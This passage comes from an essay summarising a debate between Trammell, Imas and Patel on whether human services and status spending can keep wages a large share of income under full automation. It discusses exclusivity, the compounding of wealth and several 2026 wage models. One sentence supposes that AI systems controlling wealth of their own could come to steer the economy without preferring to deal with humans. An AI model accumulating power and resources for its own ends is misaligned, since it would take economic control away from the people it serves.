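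Trammell is more convincing on this point. A medieval lord paid people to wash clothes and carry messages because no machine could do those jobs, and an observer might easily have mistaken this for a taste for human service. Billionaires' choices show that people can own every existing machine and still want human work, but not how people will react to machines that don't exist yet.

Imas was more persuasive about singers. Trammell, who had been measuring a much narrower category, conceded that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a lot and could keep rising. Imas admitted that his essay had overstated the difference between their questions, since both were asking whether new goods would outweigh the shift toward human services.

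People do most of the work in care and education today, whether or not customers prefer a person, so the size of these sectors doesn't show whether human services could keep wages a large share of income. If machines could do all of this work, people would keep only the part that customers want a person to do, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

### Whether status requires human work

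A desire for exclusivity can last forever without creating many jobs. In Imas's own research with Madarász, people offered more for an ordinary manufactured T-shirt when others couldn't have one. According to Imas's essay, even the AI-made print gained some value from being the only copy. Human work may be especially good at conveying exclusivity, but a beach house or a rare mineral can convey it too.

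Status is also a poor explanation for demand in the largest human services. Some parents pay for a school because it is exclusive, but few patients want a nurse because other patients can't have one. In his conversation with Patel, Imas put more emphasis on empathy and connection. These are better reasons to want a human nurse or therapist, but demand for them may be limited, since a patient who enjoys an hour of a nurse's company may not want ten hours of it.

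Rich people can also compete by owning things instead of buying services. Trammell's examples are sports teams, media companies and rocket companies. In the purest case, people compete for a higher place on the list of the world's richest. Patel mentions Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Today, much of the money companies invest pays workers to build things. In a fully automated economy, machines would build the data centres and rockets, so almost none of that money would go to workers.

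People who would rather accumulate wealth than spend it also tend to end up with more of it. Suppose two people start equally rich, and one reinvests enough for their fortune to grow by 5% a year while the other's grows by 2%. After 50 years, the first has 81% of their combined wealth, and after 100 years 95%. The first person's preferences then largely determine what the economy produces. AI systems that controlled wealth of their own might have the same effect, and Imas sees no reason why they would prefer dealing with humans.

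Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. He says that industrialists have sought admiration, often by building things like libraries, and that investing becomes less attractive once its returns fall. Trammell and Patel reply that great fortunes have broken up mainly because their owners died and left them to heirs or foundations that spent the money. Much longer lives, or trusts instructed to keep growing, could remove that limit. Imas agrees that much of his account would change if people could live forever.

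Status competition therefore gives much more support to Imas's claim that people will keep spending than to his claim that the money will go to workers.

### Wages, and who earns them

A falling labor share need not make workers poorer, even if it falls almost to zero. In Trammell's formula with new goods, when N rises as fast as K, the labor share falls from 9% to 0.1%. But workers can buy the same quantity of machine goods with their pay throughout, and they have a much better range of goods to choose from.

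Trammell thinks wages would rise in the simplest models of full automation. Even if robots were better than people at everything, they would be much better at some tasks than at others, so people could specialise where the gap was smallest and trade with the robots' owners. Restrepo also expects average wages to be higher than before, although they would no longer grow with the economy.

Neither result is certain. Machine-made experiences could become so good that nobody has time for human ones. The human touch could then lose its value, and Trammell accepts that wages might fall to zero. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labor income near full automation depends on two opposing changes. Machines reduce the range of tasks that need a person, while technology makes people more productive at the tasks that remain.

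Other models predict higher pay for human skills that machines can't learn. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, assumes that AI can't acquire skills that come from lived experience, such as noticing when a pupil has stopped listening, because no training data contain that experience. As AI gets cheaper, these skills become relatively scarce and their wage rises. This could happen during a long period of partial automation, but it doesn't rebut Trammell's argument, which is about machines that can do everything people do.

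The labor share would still matter if wages rose, because it determines how much of the economy's income goes to people who own capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) writes that Trammell and Patel argued in an earlier essay that, without a global progressive tax on capital, a labor share near zero would make inequality extreme. People who inherited nothing could then no longer catch up by working.

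Average pay can also rise while most workers earn less. Suppose an economy grows from $100 to $500 while its labor share falls from 60% to 20%, so total pay rises from $60 to $100. If a few stars receive $60 of it, everyone else shares $40, which is less than before. Trammell argues that his conclusion could also hold in practice if a handful of entertainers kept the labor share well above zero while typical wages shrank to a tiny fraction of GDP.

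Commenters on his Forethought essay reply that parents will still want human coaches and teachers for their children, and that patients will want human physical therapists. A singer can perform for millions of people at once, but a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time, so no star nurse can take over the market. This matters for typical wages, because a labor share of 20% that came mostly from care and teaching would support far more people than the same share from concerts and sport.
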